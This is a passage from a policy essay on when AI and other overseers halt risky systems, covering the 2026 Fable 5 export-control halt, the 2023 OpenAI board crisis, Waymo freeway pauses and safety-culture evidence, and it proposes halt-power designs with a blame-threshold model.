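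If the jailbreak was the main reason for the halt, the published evidence suggests it was a false halt. If the main reason was foreign access to Mythos, the public has very little evidence either way. Fable 5 came back with a different safeguard, so its later record can't show whether the halt was justified. Lutnick will probably never be proved right or wrong, so s, the chance that people recognise a justified halt, was close to zero. He signed anyway, as the model predicts for an overseer who expects little punishment for a false halt.

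### Who took the blame in June

Officials immediately blamed Anthropic. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had triggered the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In Axios' *They screwed us*, another said Anthropic had released the model despite knowing that a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic had said at the launch that it probably could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Both sides therefore agreed that jailbreaks were possible but disagreed about whether a company should release a model that could be jailbroken.

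Officials and Anthropic also disagreed about what happened before the letter. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours on the Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A senior White House official told Politico that they had been "begging" the company, as Bracy recounts in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic's side described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem.

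Officials said more than once that their "hands were tied". This is what Hood calls a presentational strategy, since an official who had no choice can't be blamed for choosing badly. But the officials could have given the company a weekend, or restricted Mythos 5 and not Fable 5.

Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. If so, one part of the administration approved a release that another part reversed three days later. Officials in that position would have a motive to say that the company had misled them or failed to take them seriously, whether or not it had.

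The letter probably made things easier for Amodei too. According to Politico, as cited by Bove, he had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If he had agreed, he would have had to explain to customers, and to investors ahead of a share listing, why he had released it three days earlier. Once the letter arrived, the company could describe the shutdown as compliance with the law. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic apologised for the disruption but called the order a misunderstanding and said the process had been neither transparent nor fair. It also supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases.

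Critics in Congress mostly blamed the administration as a whole. Senator Angus King said he was "a little skeptical" because of its known antipathy to Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*. Representative Bennie Thompson, a Democrat, complained that political appointees were making decisions that belonged to experts. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, thought officials were right to treat such hacking abilities as a security issue, but warned against harming American companies and network defenders.

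On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evidence, and asked whether other models had the same abilities and who in the administration would decide when access could resume. By August, five Democratic senators were criticising the administration as a whole for its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). A legal technology firm that sued on 23 June over the order named the United States as the defendant.

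Lutnick's name appeared in headlines such as Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), but Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the export control bureau, answered for the decision at a House hearing in July. He declined to confirm that Jassy had raised concerns, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belonged to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). That may simply be how the department divides its work, but it also left Kessler with less to defend.

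The halt brought Lutnick praise inside the administration. Within a week, a senior official told Axios that he was "fixing a problem". By contrast, Bessent and his allies thought that Cairncross, the cyber director, had not shown enough urgency, while Cairncross thought that the Treasury had become too involved. Some of the criticism that could hurt an official's standing with colleagues was therefore for acting too slowly, which added pressure to halt.

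People abroad had more reason to be angry but less power to do anything about it, since they could not vote out the president Lutnick served. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Some Amazon staff joked that their own company had "snitched".

The next halt happened without a letter. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government asked OpenAI around the end of June to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so. The models were still on hold on 3 July, while the company held daily technical discussions with officials. One person had predicted to Axios that companies would not dare to defy the White House after the Anthropic order. Nobody signed a public order against GPT-5.6, so critics had no official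 to name, and OpenAI could attribute the delay to the government.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and of the four directors only D'Angelo kept his board seat. Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, reported that Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, were joining a new board.

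The directors did not try to stop a product, and Toner said soon afterwards that the decision was about trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). In 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the decision came from a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than from a single cause (Fortune, 2026). McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. A board that can't rely on its chief executive's information will struggle to halt a dangerous product, so the case is still relevant to whether directors can use their power.

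The directors came under heavy pressure. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, its biggest backer, offered to hire them. According to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) report from the courtroom, McCauley said directors heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder, were calling staff to describe an "evil coup". Toner said a company lawyer told her that the dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign at once. That threat was probably weak under Delaware law, but a director who hears it from a lawyer during a crisis has little time to check.

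By the Monday, Sutskever had written publicly that he deeply regretted taking part and had signed the employees' letter calling for a reversal, according to Fortune (2023). In 2026 he explained that he changed sides because otherwise "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*).

If that account of his motives is accurate, he changed his mind because of the damage to the organisation, which belongs under B in the threshold model, and not because of blame aimed at him. The two motives are hard to separate because the people who would suffer if OpenAI collapsed were also the colleagues who were angry with him, and because the explanation he gave in court is the more honourable one.

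Sutskever had also waited a long time. He testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had spent about that long collecting evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He may have delayed because he feared the reaction, needed a majority, or wanted to be thorough.

The directors' own mistakes may also explain the reversal. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the company, concluded that the board had not realised how much dismissing Altman would destabilise OpenAI and had given him no chance to answer its concerns (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). Altman later told the court that the board had offered little justification beyond saying he had not been fully candid. The board might have been able to keep its decision if it had prepared its reasons and spoken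 to staff and Microsoft first, though Altman would then have had time to organise against it.

Later testimony partly vindicated the directors. Two and a half years after they lost their seats, Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written to the board of a "consistent pattern of lying". The jury then sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, which concerned the company's charitable mission, not whether the directors had been right.

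The directors' removal also affected later oversight. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified for Musk that she had worried the new directors had less safety experience than their predecessors. She left when the company dissolved her team. These events would give a future director at an AI company little encouragement to act, though they are better evidence about dismissing a popular chief executive than about delaying a model.

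### Anthropic's delay

Amodei had resisted withdrawing Fable 5 in June, but on 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

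The threshold model suggests one reason for the difference. Fable 5 already had a huge number of users, and Amodei had approved its release, so withdrawing it would have angered customers and implied that approving it was a mistake. Nobody depends on a model that the company has not trained, so the only identifiable people who lose from a delay are investors, and they could see that the company was still selling its existing models.

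But the evidence of danger also differed. In June Amodei thought the government was worrying about a trivial flaw, whereas by November he was publicly arguing that the whole industry should slow down. A chief executive with no fear of blame might have made both decisions.

Blame for going too fast had been growing. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, and on 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. This pressure may have made a halt more attractive, though Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September.

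Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that postponing the training run would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A halt can therefore earn a company credit for caution while doing little to reduce the risk. This doesn't mean that Amodei was insincere, and six weeks may be long enough to fix a particular security weakness.

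David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's accompanying legislative proposals "regulatory capture", meaning they would help Anthropic by burdening its competitors. Sacks was attacking the proposed laws more than the delay, and few people complain when a company postpones its own unfinished product.

### Waymo's freeway rides

On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get round the highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as it had once before in 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

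This halt was easier to defend than the one in June. Police officers had been at the closure, so the state did not have to rely on a disputed technical report. The misbehaviour was also easy to picture, so officials could expect people to see the halt as justified. Riders lost little, because Waymo's cars still ran on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week. A department issues California's permits, and the cars carried Waymo's name, so the publicity fell on the company.

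The officials also had a lot to lose by waiting. If a car had hit a road worker the following week, anyone could have asked why the state had let it stay on the freeway after the first warning. Fear of blame and concern for road workers were both reasons not to wait, so we can't tell from this case which of them mattered.

It is unclear whether the halt prevented harm. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. If that advantage also holds on freeways, moving passengers into human-driven cars could cause more injuries than it prevents. But most of Waymo's record comes from slower roads, and the average is weak evidence of how its cars behave around a construction closure. A rider hurt in an ordinary taxi because no Waymo was available would be unlikely to blame the state.

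### The directors of the testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models. Its director can't order a company to withdraw a model, but CAISI's objections helped prolong the June halt, so the director has some influence over how long a halt lasts. Two people left or lost the director's post between April and July 2026.

The department first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon. In the department's milder account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, officials selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still going through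 the hiring process, and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

Burns can't have lost the post for halting anything, because he lost it two months before the June order and had halted nothing. According to the *Post*, his past employer counted against him. A past employer can create a real conflict of interest, but recusal was another remedy, as with Missy Cummings at NHTSA.

Fall resigned after about three months, in the month after the June order. A Commerce official told Mills that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, the new head of the centre's parent agency, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman took over as acting director. No report links Fall's exit to CAISI's recent push for stricter fixes from Anthropic or to the industry's recent criticism of the order, although the timing invites suspicion. The arrival of a permanent agency head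 is enough to explain a temporary appointee's departure.

Neither exit is therefore evidence that the government punished someone for a halt, but they could still affect the centre's behaviour. Staff saw one director fail to take up the job properly and another leave within a few months. They may conclude that powerful people will notice whom they have worked for and what they find. An acting director who also has a whole agency to run may have less time to defend an unwelcome test result.

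### Law, politics and rivalry

Who acted depended first on who had the legal power. Kessler told the House committee that a letter of the kind Lutnick sent does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licences. If the law had required their agreement, the models might well have stayed online on 12 June, however worried officials were. California could bar Waymo through its permit system, while the European Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect in June. Differences between countries in the number of halts would therefore partly reflect differences in their laws.

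Politics explains some of the behaviour that seems to come from fear of blame. Lutnick took less risk in halting a product from a company the president's allies disliked than he would have in halting a friendlier company's product. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated. Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI received a request, but GPT-5.6 had not yet been released to the public and OpenAI agreed to the limits, so the difference may not have involved favouritism.

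Commercial rivalry may also have contributed. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and nobody has named the other companies that called officials. A competitor has much to gain from a halt. But Amazon had put at least $13 billion into Anthropic, and Jassy had spoken of a risk from every company's models. It is unclear whether he expected export controls to follow. Overseers can't safely ignore a rival's warning, because it may be true and ignoring it would then look damning. Companies can therefore use an overseer's fear of blame against each other.

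The sequence of events is also in doubt. According to the *Washington Post*, the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's warning gave officials an occasion for a halt that some of them already wanted. Gizmodo pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Post*, which is a reason for some caution about a story that makes Amazon's role look smaller. Semafor, a separate newsroom, reported suspected Chinese access, which makes the *Post*'s account more believable.

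The end of the halt is just as hard to attribute. Some outlets thought that criticism from industry and fear of foreign competition had changed officials' minds, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes this as analysis, not an official explanation. The official account is that Anthropic met the conditions, and it had a strong reason to do so because it wanted to list its shares.

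These few cases can't separate the causes, because any two of them differ in several ways at once, including the kind of overseer, system and law. They also don't show how often blame determines whether a system is halted, because they leave out every halt that someone considered but didn't carry out. And they reveal little about b_M. No overseer in these cases let a system run, saw it cause a disaster and was then blamed by name, so they were all guessing how bad that would be.

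## Designing a halt power that people will use

Airlines, oil companies and hospitals let quite junior staff stop dangerous work. They have much more experience with this than anyone has with halting AI systems, and most of it is discouraging, because people often hold back even where a written policy tells them to stop the work.

### How often people stop dangerous work

A pilot who comes in too fast, too high or not yet set up to land is flying an unstable approach. Most airlines then require a "go-around", in which the pilot abandons the landing, climbs away and tries again. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around.

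Fear of the employer explains little of this. In a survey reported in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), only 3–7% of pilots said their company reprimanded people for going around, while 43–50% said it reprimanded people for landing from an unstable approach. The researchers randomly assigned pilots who had done both in the past five years to recall one or the other. Those recalling a landing had thought the approach much less risky than those recalling a go-around (2.4 against 4.2 on a six-point scale), but reported only slightly more pressure from other pilots to land.

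In the threshold model, these pilots differed mainly in p, their estimate of the danger. Memory may exaggerate this difference, since pilots who landed safely know that nothing went wrong. Many of the landings may also have been reasonable, because go-arounds are risky too, and flight crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome. But pilots who had landed tended to agree afterwards that they should not have, which suggests that some of them had misjudged the risk.

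Anger from colleagues matters more in other industries. *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011) reports a consultancy's survey of more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. Nearly all (97%) said company policy allowed them to stop unsafe work, yet they stepped in on only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. A quarter usually kept quiet because they expected the other person to become defensive or angry, and a fifth because they thought speaking up would make no difference. The consultancy trains people to intervene, so it had an interest in finding a problem that training could solve.

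Hospital staff hold back about as often. In *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation*, from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, about half of the health workers who saw a mistake or a broken rule confronted the person and fully stated their concern. In *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version*, a survey of 314 health workers, the most common barrier to speaking up was fear of negative reactions (41%). People seem to expect to speak up more often than they do. Schwappach and Gehring (2014) gave 1,013 cancer nurses and doctors imaginary cases in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, and 74–96% said they would speak up to a supervisor who failed to check a prescription. An overseer's promise to halt a dangerous system is similarly weak evidence that they would do it.

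*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a three-month study of repair crews at a water company. Operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew, often because they lacked the right equipment or would run out of time. Nobody asked them to justify handing over a job, and most did not think of it as a safety decision. When a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they tended to carry on.

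The study covered only ten operators in six crews, and most of their stops cost the company little, whereas an AI halt can cost millions. Still, the result suggests having a fallback ready for users, such as the previous version of a model, before anyone needs to withdraw the new one. The public then loses less from a halt and has less reason to be angry with the person who ordered it.

### Approval before release or intervention afterwards

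Requiring approval before release is the only design choice that works when an overseer is too afraid to act, because the system stays off the market until someone approves it. The best evidence for this is that drug regulators are slow to approve. Pilots and factory workers have the opposite default, since a landing or a job continues unless somebody stops it.

Requiring approval delays deployment, which hurts people who may never learn what they missed. Developers will also press for deadlines, and the FDA's record suggests that deadlines can lead officials to approve products they would otherwise have studied longer. Since people are slow to withdraw what they approved themselves, a different official should decide on withdrawals.

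Requiring approval makes most sense when nobody can undo a release, as when a company publishes a model's weights. The case for it is weaker when a model runs on the company's own servers and can be switched off. A legislature could require approval for publishing the weights of the most capable models and for launching a model far stronger than its predecessors, and rely on intervention for everything else.

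### Triggers written in advance

A written trigger specifies an event that should make an overseer halt the system, such as outside testers getting past a safeguard. Like advice to stop, it lowers the blame for a halt and raises the blame for letting the system run. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review, describes nurses who questioned doctors only in particular circumstances, such as when hospital policy supported them. Vague rules discourage halts. Professional Safety (2024) argues that ambiguity makes a risk seem less real, so workers become less likely to stop.

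Airlines already have precise triggers for abandoning a landing, with limits for speed, height and rate of descent. Pilots ignore them about 97% of the time, so a rule evidently needs more than precision. Pilots told Blajev and Curtis's researchers that the criteria were unrealistic, and managers seldom followed up when someone broke them. A couple of airlines said privately that their pilots complied almost every time, so the problem is probably solvable. Blajev and Curtis thought automatic alerts in the cockpit might be the most effective remedy. They also wanted managers to set targets for compliance and investigate every unstable landing without punishing the crew.

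Havinga and colleagues saw only one of the water crews' jobs stopped over a checklist requirement, a repair beside a railway that needed a rail observer. The operator remembered that rule without opening the list. Crews ignored items they thought were impossible to meet, because another crew would have faced the same conditions. People are also likely to ignore an AI trigger that every comparable model would fail.

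The failure of a safeguard, such as a monitoring system that stops working, would be a better trigger for halting an AI deployment than imminent danger, because an overseer can establish it without predicting a catastrophe. American offshore oil rules let workers stop a job when danger is imminent. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016) objected to that limit in its investigation of the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Oil rigs rely on several barriers against disaster, so the loss of one should be enough to stop work even if the others hold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would likewise let the Commerce Secretary act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk".

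Triggers have drawbacks. Developers may train a model to pass the test without making it safer, and a crude rule will halt harmless systems. Blajev and Curtis worried that the existing guidance led pilots to abandon landing approaches that carried very little risk. One compromise is to make the halt automatic but let a named person override it with written reasons, so that somebody has to sign for continuing rather than for halting.

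### One name, a committee or an unnamed panel

A single named overseer can act within the hour, and everybody knows whom to question afterwards, but that person also attracts all the threats and lobbying. A committee spreads the blame, but each member can wait for another to speak. The subjects in the drug experiment showed how readily people pass on a hard choice. Members of an unnamed panel are safest from harassment, although the public can't check whether they own shares in a competitor.

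There is little evidence about which arrangement produces better halts, so the choice rests largely on related cases. OpenAI's four directors acted as a group in 2023, but they were still named individually and lost the fight, so a very small committee offers little protection from personal blame. FDA reviewers have had more protection, because critics usually attack the agency. In the cockpit, it seemed to matter whether somebody raised the question of abandoning the landing. In Blajev and Curtis's survey, 56% of pilots describing a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to do it, compared with 13% of those describing a landing. Some of that gap must come from the approaches themselves, since an alarming approach makes a colleague more likely to speak up and the crew more likely to go around.

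A workable combination would give one named official the job of proposing a halt, and give a panel of five or seven a fixed number of days to vote on it. The panel would publish its members' names and financial interests at once, but their individual votes only after a year or so, when people are less angry. Critics could still harass the whole panel, and publishing votes late would make it harder to hold a member to account for a bad one. If waiting for the vote would be dangerous, the official should be able to halt the system alone until the panel meets.

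### Judging the process or the outcome

Psychologists long favoured process accountability (answering for how a decision was made) over outcome accountability (answering for its results). In laboratory studies, people who expected to answer for results tended to stick with failing choices and to think in less complex ways. However, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability gave better judgements on simple tasks but not on more complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others.

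A much longer experiment supported holding people accountable for outcomes. It ran from August 2014 to June 2015 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. About 1,850 people each answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers gave the main groups the same training and randomly assigned forecasters to one of three kinds of accountability. One group was accountable only for accuracy. The process group was accountable for the quality of its reasoning and for working habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years. A hybrid group was equally accountable for accuracy and process.

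The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the error from 0 (perfect) to 2. The outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33, and the outcome group's lead over the process group grew over the months. Among individual forecasters, the gap between the outcome and process groups was small, and the hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group. One clear benefit of process accountability was that other forecasters changed their predictions after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group.

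*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments, including the tournament. Overall, neither kind of accountability led to better performance than the other. Outcome accountability did better on the six complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability did better on the three simple ones, by about one. But results varied widely between experiments, and two doctoral candidates decided which tasks counted as complex. The analysis also lists identical group sizes for two experiments, which looks like a copying error. By contrast, van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, found that managers choosing which projects to fund, which is not a simple task, decided better under a process focus.

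Judging overseers by outcomes would mostly mean punishing them for missed halts that became public. An overseer may face two serious decisions in a term, and a justified halt usually produces no outcome that anyone can see. The evidence that appears to favour judging complex decisions like these by outcomes comes from forecasters, who learned the answer to a question about three times a month and whose questions all had clear answers.

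It is therefore better to judge the halt itself by process, and to score the overseer's general judgement on smaller questions whose outcomes become known. Overseers could state the probability that testers will bypass a given safeguard within 30 days, or that a developer will report a serious incident that quarter. After a year, reviewers would have dozens of forecasts to check. The hybrid group's results suggest that judging people on both process and outcomes reduces accuracy only slightly. The main drawbacks are the paperwork and the risk that overseers will write their reasons to please the reviewer.

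### Tenure, indemnity and security

Legal protection can backfire if it comes with an obligation. The American offshore rules give workers "the responsibility and authority" to stop dangerous work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) pointed out that a worker who stops a job may face criticism, while one who doesn't may be blamed for the accident. Some will respond by trying not to notice hazards. Under British rules, the powers of offshore safety representatives impose no duty on them, and Norwegian law frees representatives from liability for losses when they halt work. CSB regarded this removal of blame as crucial, but based its argument on the wording of the rules, not on counts of how often people stop work.

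AI overseers differ from rig workers because judging danger is their job, so they should not be freed from every duty. A duty to decide by a set date whether to halt, and to give written reasons, would stop them from ignoring a warning. A duty to halt, however, would expose them to blame for every danger they failed to foresee and give them a reason to commission fewer tests.

Indemnity means that the employer pays the legal costs and any damages for a decision made in good faith. Italy's 2020 decree on officials' liability illustrates that it matters whether the protection covers acting or doing nothing, so an indemnity meant to encourage halts has to cover the order to halt.

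Fear of dismissal can keep people from halting dangerous work. After three workers died on an oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico in 2012, contractors there told investigators that they had not stopped the work because they feared losing their jobs. Tenure would protect overseers from being fired for delaying a launch, which whistleblower laws mostly fail to do. An overseer could serve a fixed term of, say, five years, with removal only for stated reasons such as misconduct. The drawback is that tenure would also protect an incompetent overseer.

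None of this makes colleagues less angry. A consultant quoted by ISHN, a safety trade magazine, said that stop-work policies remove only the fear of formal punishment. A superior who supports the overseer in front of the product team may reduce that anger more than a contract can. Protecting overseers from strangers' threats requires different measures, including home security, removal of private addresses from public records, and police contacts arranged before the first controversial decision. Small agencies will need a central government to pay for these measures, which should also cover the overseer's family.

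### Short halts with a published review

A ten-day halt is easier to order than an indefinite one because customers lose less, the overseer claims less certainty, and everyone knows when an explanation is due. A published review then gives the evidence and the decision on whether the system will return, and with what changes.

A go-around is also a reversible halt that usually takes only a few minutes, yet pilots seldom choose it. Making a halt brief and reversible is not enough if people see no danger. Even a short interruption can do damage if a hospital depends on the model. Companies could reduce that damage by building ways to switch off one function or one group of users. In June 2026, Anthropic had to cut off everybody because it could not tell foreign users from American ones.

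How a halt ends matters as much as how long it lasts. If the system returns automatically, the developer may wait out the halt, and the overseer then has to find the courage to order another. If the system stays off until somebody approves its return, a short halt can drag on because nobody wants to sign the approval. The least bad rule may be to let the system return automatically only if the panel has published its review, and to give the panel a deadline for publishing. A panel that misses the deadline should have to explain the delay publicly each week until it publishes.

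Publishing a detailed account of a weakness may help attackers. The review can leave out how to exploit the weakness and still include who tested the system, what they found and which other systems they compared it with.

### Recording what a halt prevented

A record can raise s, the chance that people recognise a justified halt. Before the halt, the overseer writes down what harm they expect, how it would happen and how soon. Testers then try to produce that harm with the halted system in isolation. If similar systems remain in use elsewhere, the overseer also tracks what happens with them. Harm in countries where thalidomide was sold showed that Frances Kelsey had been right to refuse it.

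The record should also cover decisions to let a system run. In *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, 83% of staff had voiced a safety concern in the past four weeks, but 41% had also held one back at least once. A log of only the voiced concerns would have made the clinics look more open than they were. Blajev and Curtis's proposal to follow up every unstable landing addresses this problem because it examines cases in which nobody stopped.

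Testers can show that a halted system was able to do harm, but seldom that it would have done so. An outside body should choose the testers, because critics will suspect the results if the overseer does. Better records will also expose false halts more clearly, which is useful for the public but may be unwelcome to an overseer who expects to be wrong fairly often.

### How far to lower the halt threshold

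The formula from the section on predicting an overseer's mistakes gives a rough idea of which changes matter most. Start with the overseer whose threshold there was 37%, who expects 40 units of blame for a false halt (b_F) and 20 for a missed one (b_M):

(10 + 40) / (100 + 10 + 20 + 0.1 × 40) = 50 / 134 = 37%

An overseer with no fear of blame would halt a system once its chance of being dangerous reached 9%. To see the effect of using a different threshold, suppose an overseer must decide whether to halt 110 systems, of which 100 each have a 6% chance of being dangerous and ten each have a 25% chance. The last column gives the sum of the expected harm from systems left running and the benefits lost through false halts.

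| Change to the post | b_F | b_M | s | Halt threshold | Expected public loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 0.1 | 37% | 850 |
| Better records of what halts prevented | 40 | 20 | 0.8 | 31% | 850 |
| Indemnity, tenure and security | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 15% | 675 |
| All of these | 10 | 20 | 0.8 | 14% | 675 |
| Severe punishment for missed halts | 40 | 200 | 0.1 | 16% | 675 |
| Credit for every halt | −5 | 20 | 0.1 | 4% | 1,015 |

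Better records protect the overseer only when the system really was dangerous, and at a 25% chance of danger, three halts in four will be false. Cutting the blame for a false halt from 40 to 10 helps much more, and once that is done, better records add little. They may still be worth keeping because they help the next overseer estimate the chance of danger.

Severely punishing missed halts moves the threshold to nearly the same place, but makes the job far more frightening. An overseer who keeps a system in use when it has a 10% chance of being dangerous would expect 20 units of blame instead of 2. Sensible people might refuse the post, and those who took it might avoid finding out how dangerous a system was.

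The last row shows how reform can go too far. If the overseer earns credit for every halt, right or wrong, the threshold falls to 4% and all 110 systems go off the market. The public then loses more than it did under the timid overseer, because 94 of the 100 low-risk systems would have been harmless. Removing all blame for false halts without adding credit gives a threshold of 8%, slightly below the ideal, because the overseer still fears a missed halt. With a different mix of systems, the timid overseer could easily do worse than the eager one, so anyone setting up a post needs at least a rough idea of how many risky and low-risk systems it will handle.

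Shorter halts also lower the chance of danger at which an overseer should act. If a ten-day halt costs the public 2 units instead of 10, and the review reliably catches any danger, an overseer who doesn't fear blame should order one at a 2% chance of danger. With b_F at 10, b_M at 20 and s at 0.1, an overseer who fears blame would wait for 10%. An overseer who orders a short halt can therefore seem bold by past standards and still act too late.

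Nobody can measure these quantities directly in a real person, but the pattern of decisions gives some indication of them. If reviewers lift nearly every halt without requiring any change, the threshold for halting is probably too low. If serious incidents keep happening after written warnings that nobody acted on, it is probably too high.

### Careless and captured overseers

Protecting officials from blame may also protect those who are lazy or corrupt. An overseer nobody can dismiss might halt systems on a hunch, stop reading test reports, or do favours for a company that has promised them a job. When Italy repealed the crime of abuse of office, critics objected that favouritism would go unpunished along with honest mistakes.

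Indemnity can cover honest errors when the overseer recorded the reasons for the decision, and exclude bribes, hidden financial interests and decisions made without looking at the evidence. It also need not cover missed halts. In the worked example, the protected overseer still expects 20 units of blame for letting a dangerous system run, and so has a reason to keep reading the reports.

Under pure process accountability, an overseer can become careless and follow the guidelines without thinking. Something like this may have happened to the tournament's process group, which learned less over time than the outcome group. Regularly scoring overseers' forecasts would help, because a careless overseer's predictions should get worse, and it wouldn't punish anyone for a single halt.

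Capture is harder to prevent. A secure term makes an overseer less dependent on the goodwill of a minister or a company, but a long one gives the overseer time to become friends with the developers' staff. A ban on working for the companies for a few years afterwards would help, but it would deter some well-qualified candidates. Overseers should also declare contacts with a developer's competitors, who may want a halt for their own benefit. Some bad decisions will still go unpunished. That is acceptable if unprotected overseers would have let dangerous systems run, but not if most of the systems are nearly harmless.

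### Questions for judging an existing post

- If the holder does nothing for a month, does the system run or stay off?
- Can the holder halt a system alone today, and has anyone checked that the technical means work?
- Which finding would require a halt or a written explanation for not ordering one, and who can change that rule?
- What would users fall back on while the system was off?
- Who can dismiss the holder, on what grounds, and how soon after a halt?
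- Who would pay for a lawyer or a guard, and is the arrangement already in place?
- Does anyone review the decisions to let a system run?
- How would the public learn that a halt had been justified?
- Where did the holder work before, and where could they work next?
- When did somebody last use the power, and what happened to that person?
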